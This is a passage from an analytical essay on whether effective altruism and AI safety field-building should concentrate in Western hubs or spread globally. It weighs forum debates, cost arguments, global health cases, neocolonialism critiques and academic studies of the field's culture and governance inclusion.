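The post is good evidence that people in Colombia think of different questions, but weaker evidence that the movement had reached wrong answers. Aristizábal didn't hold strong positions on most of the questions and thought others might already have studied some of them. National groups could test the movement's answers by ranking problems themselves, as EA Philippines had begun to do. If groups in several countries kept disagreeing with 80,000 Hours, that would suggest a Western blind spot. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the groups would probably have learned their methods from the same books.

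### Kaleem's "global" and "narrow" strategies

Three years later, *An Elephant in the Community Building room* (Kaleem, 2023) stated the choice most directly. Kaleem, who had moved from South Africa to the United States for university, described two strategies for building the movement. "Global EA" spreads its ideas as widely as possible, on the grounds that anyone can do far more good than they otherwise would and that talented people could be anywhere. "Narrow EA" starts from the claim that a few people have most of the power, and tries to persuade them, or others likely to join them, to use it well.

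Kaleem used to believe in the global strategy but had come to favour the narrow one, while admitting to having little empirical evidence and perhaps setting up a false choice. Kaleem counted China as a centre of power, alongside the US, the UK and the EU, so the narrow strategy isn't the same as a Western one. A funder with this view might pay for a group at Tsinghua University before one in Leeds. Kaleem also thought diversity could be very important to doing narrow outreach well.

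Kaleem mainly asked for openness. The Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy seemed to have already chosen the narrow strategy without saying so. Kaleem understood why they might keep quiet, since announcing it would look like telling most of the world that it had no part in the most important decisions. But the silence caused distress and wasted the time of people trying to join or build the movement. James Herbert, a commenter, also had the impression that Open Philanthropy's staff had chosen the narrow strategy.

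The Centre's community grants now support only one group across Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which is consistent with that suspicion, but a list of grants doesn't show why the Centre chose them. A blunt answer would be kinder than vague encouragement, because an organiser in Jakarta who knew that no salary was likely could look for another funder or get a different job.

### The case for concentration

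The best argument for concentration is that a few companies and governments will make most of the decisions about the most advanced AI. A congressional aide can change a bill that binds OpenAI, which an equally able aide in Brasília can't do. Anyone who wants to influence those decisions needs to know the people who make them, and often has to live near them.

Being close to colleagues also saves time. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Researchers in the same place can discuss results without waiting for publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this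 field.

Short timelines strengthen the case for geographic concentration. Michael_PJ, replying to Kaleem, thought the global strategy looked better on longer timelines. If Nigeria is a world power in 50 years, a community there could be a good investment now, but its influence would come too late to affect AGI in 2032. Michael_PJ didn't think this settled the matter, because the benefits of solving problems early can also compound.

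#### How much distance costs

Kaleem's third argument was that flying someone from India or South Africa to a conference in Britain or America often cost about four times as much as a local attendee's travel, and that the movement was nowhere near running out of potential recruits in Britain and America.

Travel is only part of the cost of a conference. If the organisers spend $1,000 on each place, plus $300 on travel for a local attendee or $1,200 for a distant one, the totals are $1,300 and $2,200. The distant attendee would then need to benefit 1.7 times as much to justify the expense, not four times. MvK, another commenter, objected that the problem arises only because the main conferences are in Britain and America. Kaleem replied that senior people attend those conferences, and that flying them all to India would cost even more.

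Kaleem also felt guilty about the money spent on moving to Boston, because a local graduate could have done the same work. Several readers disagreed with this reasoning. One pointed out that a Bostonian who took the job would have left some other useful work undone. Another, Yellow, argued that if recruiting one more organiser wasn't worth the price of a move, the work probably wasn't worth a local's time either. Linch estimated the one-time cost of moving at between $5,000 and $100,000. Spread over 20 years of work, $50,000 comes to $2,500 a year, which is small next to a salary.

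These replies are convincing for people who move for a job and stay in the field, but less so for conference guests, many of whom will never work in it. The cost of bringing people from far away is therefore a reason to be selective about flights, but not a good reason to recruit only people who already live nearby.

### The case for looking further afield

Nobody has measured how much talent the field misses. Visa rules, months without pay and the need for fluent English clearly keep some people out, and the low share of survey respondents in poorer countries is consistent with that. But these facts don't show how many of the people kept out would have done better work than those who got in. The crowded programmes in Cape Town and Bogotá don't show this either, since they are mainly evidence of demand.

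One of Kaleem's commenters, freedomandutility, made a more practical case for the global strategy. Salaries and events cost less in poorer countries, so the same grant should bring in more people. Freedomandutility would still have put Oxford and Harvard first, but favoured Delhi and Nairobi over less influential British universities such as Durham and Sussex. Chris Leong leaned toward the narrow strategy but agreed that each extra graduate of an elite Western university adds less than the one before, so the two had similar views on how to use the next grant.

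Freedomandutility also suggested training people for government careers in very small countries, because those countries have outsized influence in international organisations. Alex D, who identified as entrenched in the narrow camp, hadn't heard this argument and thought it was very good. The approach works best in organisations where each country has one vote. It would help someone seeking a United Nations resolution on AI, but not someone trying to change a company's testing policy.

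A commenter called titotal was more worried about the decisions a narrow group would make. Titotal argued that effective altruists do seek power over AI, which isn't wrong in itself. But if everyone who gains it comes from the same privileged minority, they may miss things that others would notice, or drift toward serving people like themselves without meaning to. Freedomandutility thought the risk was greater because the movement's priorities are so uncertain, and self-interest can tip a decision unnoticed when evidence is weak.

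### Three cases from global health

In 2022 four effective altruists in Wellington, New Zealand, looked for concrete examples of the harm a narrow membership might do. Their essay used three cases from global health.

GiveWell has to decide how much saving a life is worth compared with raising someone's income. It had relied on the median of its staff's opinions. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people in Ghana and Kenya similar to those its charities help. Respondents placed 1.7 times the staff's median value on preventing a death, and 4.9 times the median on the lives of children under five.

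GiveWell gave more weight to health as a result, though it calculated that its near-term grants would stay the same. The four critics thought GiveWell should have quickly commissioned a better survey, and objected that its revised method gave 60 per cent of the weight to donors' views. The survey had serious flaws, since people could put an infinite value on a life or say what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. GiveWell has since funded more research on the question, which partly answers the criticism.

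The New Zealand case didn't involve an effective altruist organisation. In October 2021, 49 per cent of eligible Māori had received two doses of a Covid vaccine, compared with 72 per cent of all eligible people. The government had begun giving more money to Māori health providers that August, and between early October and early December the number of vaccinated Māori rose by 54.7 per cent, twice the national increase. A group that starts behind can show a larger percentage increase with the same effort, so the comparison somewhat overstates what the providers achieved. But the providers knew things that officials didn't. During the 2020 lockdown, one Māori community centre delivered food to people's doors because they could lose standing if they were seen at a food bank.

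The last case was Suvita, a charity that encourages parents in India to vaccinate their children. It sends text reminders and asks well-connected villagers to spread the word. Its co-founder Varsha Venugopal thought that growing up in India had probably helped, but warned that her middle-class experience might not match that of people elsewhere in the country. Suvita also drew on a randomised trial, so local knowledge wasn't the only reason for its success.

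#### Whether the lesson applies to AI

The four critics were fairly confident that low geographic diversity made the movement less effective, but they rated the effect as medium, and only for causes other than the long-term future. They didn't claim to have shown anything about AI governance.

In the two vaccination cases, an effective vaccine already existed, and the difficulty was getting a community to accept it. AI governance has the same difficulty when a government has to enforce a rule or decide whether to join a treaty, and in Indonesia, someone who knows the relevant ministry will probably handle this better than a visitor from London. But if a company in San Francisco is deciding whether to delay a model, the people with local knowledge are in San Francisco. The lesson therefore supports spreading some work out geographically and keeping other work concentrated.

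Another difference is that New Zealand's officials could see within months that their plan was failing, while a group with a mistaken theory about AGI might not find out for a decade, or at all. Slow or missing feedback makes an outside check more valuable, but it also makes it harder to prove that the check helped.

GiveWell's survey may be the easiest of the three examples to copy. Researchers could ask people in Kenya and India how they would weigh getting new medicines sooner against a given chance of an AI disaster. The answers would show whether the people making this trade-off have similar values to the people it affects, though they wouldn't help estimate how likely a disaster is.

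### The charge of neocolonialism

Some critics go further and call effective altruism neocolonial. The word usually refers to the power that richer countries keep over former colonies through money, institutions and cultural influence. Critics of effective altruism use it for several accusations, most of which are about aid.

One criticism is that charities treat the symptoms of poverty rather than its causes. The economist Angus Deaton argues that development is a political problem and that aid often makes the politics worse. However, the anthropologist China Scherz found that many people in Uganda would rather receive food, medicine or money than "capacity-building". There is also no good evidence that bed nets or vaccines keep people poor.

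Critics also argue that outside help makes countries dependent. The political scientist Emily Clough warns that a government may cut its own services where a charity provides good ones, which would hurt people the charity doesn't reach. The philosopher Larry Temkin adds that foreign organisations can hire skilled staff away from the public sector. A defender of effective altruism replied that the movement spends only about a dollar a year for each person in extreme poverty, too little to displace a government.

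That reply doesn't answer Temkin's argument as it applies to AI. A country may have only a few lawyers who understand the technology, and a London fellowship could take one of them. That lawyer might return with better training, or might never have found a government job on AI at home. The fellowships don't publish how many fellows return, so nobody can tell whether countries gain or lose overall.

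The strongest accusation is that effective altruists don't listen. Anthony Kalulu, a farmer and activist in Uganda, says the movement excludes the poor even more than older foundations do, since those occasionally fund small grassroots projects. Defenders point to GiveDirectly, which gives people cash to spend as they like and accepts it when a village refuses. One defender also compared public health programmes to tap water that meets international standards, which people in rich countries happily drink without having been consulted. The comparison is fair for malaria, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but not for AI policy, where people may disagree about how much risk to accept and who should benefit.

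Expanding abroad could even strengthen this complaint. A foreign donor who pays for bed nets has little influence over a country's politics, but one who pays for policy researchers may help decide which risks its ministers hear about. ILINA's fellows are African, but some of their suggested topics reflect a concern about existential risk that came largely from outside Africa. Local researchers would be more independent if they could choose their own questions and apply to more than one funder.

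### Whose evidence counts

Matthew Doran, a recent Oxford geography graduate, thought the problem lay in how effective altruists decide what they know. In *Capitalism, power and epistemology* (2022), he argued that they ask how certain a piece of evidence is but rarely ask which kinds of evidence they accept. They trust numbers, trials and research from elite universities, mostly in English. Their recommendations are therefore the most effective by the standards of people at wealthy institutions, and may not be the ones recipients would choose.

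Doran imagines a billionaire who wants to protect a patch of rainforest. A grantmaker first suggests vitamins and minerals for poor countries, because their benefits are easier to measure. When the billionaire insists, the grantmaker calculates the forest's value from scientific papers in English. The people who live in the forest may be asking for legal rights to their land, which could protect the forest better but would be hard to include in the calculation. Doran doesn't claim to know which solution would work best, and thinks a commentator in England shouldn't claim to.

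Work on AI fits part of this argument poorly, because effective altruists spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it without trials to guide them. They are clearly willing to act on things they can't measure well. But the lack of trials makes Doran's question about who decides more important. A doctor in Accra can check a malaria drug trial and show that a funder in San Francisco has misread it, whereas a funder's response to a forecast about AGI depends much more on whose judgement the funder already trusts.

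Doran also argues, more broadly, that effective altruism props up capitalism by making its effects less harsh. Someone can reject that argument and still want to know why a grantmaker consulted one group and not another.

### Academic studies of the field's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *First Monday*, is the most detailed academic account of how people come to share this judgement. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, held together by four activities: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

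Their introduction follows an imagined computer science student at an American university. The student reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, joins online forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job working on language models at a tech company. By then, the community that shaped the student's decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments. In this account, a careers service not only fills jobs but also helps decide who will be making the arguments in a few years' time. 80,000 Hours does favour applicants who have read its material, though it has good practical reasons to prefer people who know the subject.

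In an interview on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They tended to read the same few books. Much of their research appeared on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

This explains how a belief spreads, but not whether it is true. Medical students read the same textbooks too, and most of what they learn is right. The study also describes a largely online culture, so a reading group in Nairobi can pass on the same assumptions as one in Berkeley.

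#### London and the Bay Area

The case against physical closeness is clearer in the article by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. In London and the Bay Area, some researchers live with, work with and date one another, and may know their funders socially. The article warns that such a group can mistake agreement for truth, and gives the example of the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called this focus misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.

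The example is a weaker argument for spreading out. WhiteBox Research in Manila and two of Condor's alumni in Brazil also chose to teach mechanistic interpretability. They were far from California but had the same agenda, perhaps because they relied on the same reading, mentors and funders. A programme that wants new ideas from Manila probably has to let people there choose the subject.

#### Studies since 2024

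*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that AI safety's ties to effective altruism encouraged people to think alike and excluded outsiders. It also describes how the field has since responded to such criticism by broadening to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) compares 2,182 papers on AI safety with 4,226 on AI ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and training models to behave well together made up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Almost 94 per cent relied on automated measurements, and only about 1 per cent studied people, which is a narrow range of methods for a field concerned with how AI will affect everyone. But nearly all these papers came from technical conferences, where governance researchers publish less, so the figures are weak evidence about work at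 GovAI or RAND.

Outside checks also seem rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten papers on making AI behave as intended cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations.

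None of these studies compares people in the hubs with people elsewhere. They give some reason to think the field has narrow habits, but no evidence that geography caused them. A funder could test this cheaply by giving the same hundred grant applications to a panel in London and another in Delhi to score independently. If the panels mostly agreed, adding people from Delhi would still be fair but less likely to change the decisions.

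### Who gets a say

James Herbert, commenting on Kaleem's post, argued that a group could have excellent judgement and still have no right to decide for everyone else. He suggested that the narrow strategy might be wrong even if it worked, because steering society without wide participation is probably unethical. Chris Leong replied that almost nobody would sit and wait for disaster because their group wasn't diverse enough, and that people with unusual influence should use it for everyone's benefit and watch for their own blind spots. Herbert accepted part of this but worried that such reasoning could justify almost anything if people were certain enough about the danger.

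Much depends on whether the group is publishing arguments or writing rules. A researcher who publishes an argument about AI doesn't need anyone's permission, because readers can ignore it. But an official who writes a binding rule needs authority, and an American official gets it from American voters and courts, not from the people in Lagos whom the rule may also affect. The dispute over Horizon's fellows in Congress shows that Americans can object to this kind of influence too, so moving some of the work abroad wouldn't remove the problem.

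There is better evidence about which countries take part than about what difference it makes. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that only two of the eleven members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Kenya and Singapore, are from the Global South. The institutes focus on the most advanced models and dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The paper argues that harm from the AI systems poorer countries already use falls outside the institutes' remit, so adding two more members from the Global South might not change much unless the agenda changed too.

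*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that most countries aren't directly involved in international discussions about AI. It argues for including them out of fairness and to understand how AI affects different communities, but suggests that the strongest argument is practical. As with climate change and pandemics, rules that cover only some countries may not work, because dangerous activity can move elsewhere. A government that helped write a rule may also be more willing to enforce it. These practical reasons apply even for someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe.

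The case for involving many countries in AI governance is weaker today because few can build the most advanced systems. A deal between the United States and China could cover most of the immediate danger, and would take less time than getting 190 governments to agree. If the technology becomes cheaper and spreads, the countries left out of that deal will matter more.

Including a government doesn't guarantee its people a say. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 36 of 135 countries had working arrangements for civil society groups to take part in AI governance. Countries in the Global South scored 27 on average, compared with 55 in the Global North, but they accounted for 203 of the 306 new cases in which a country's policies covered one of the index's topics. Many of these governments are therefore already writing policies and could use trained staff, whether or not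 they are invited to international meetings.

Effective altruists can't give those countries a vote in Washington or in a company's boardroom, but they can pay for people to advise the governments that have a seat, and they can publish their own reasoning early enough for others to challenge it. Although this wouldn't fully satisfy Herbert, it would help with the weakest point in Leong's argument from emergency, which is that the people who say there is no time to consult everyone are often the ones who estimated how much time is left. Someone outside their circle should at least check that estimate.
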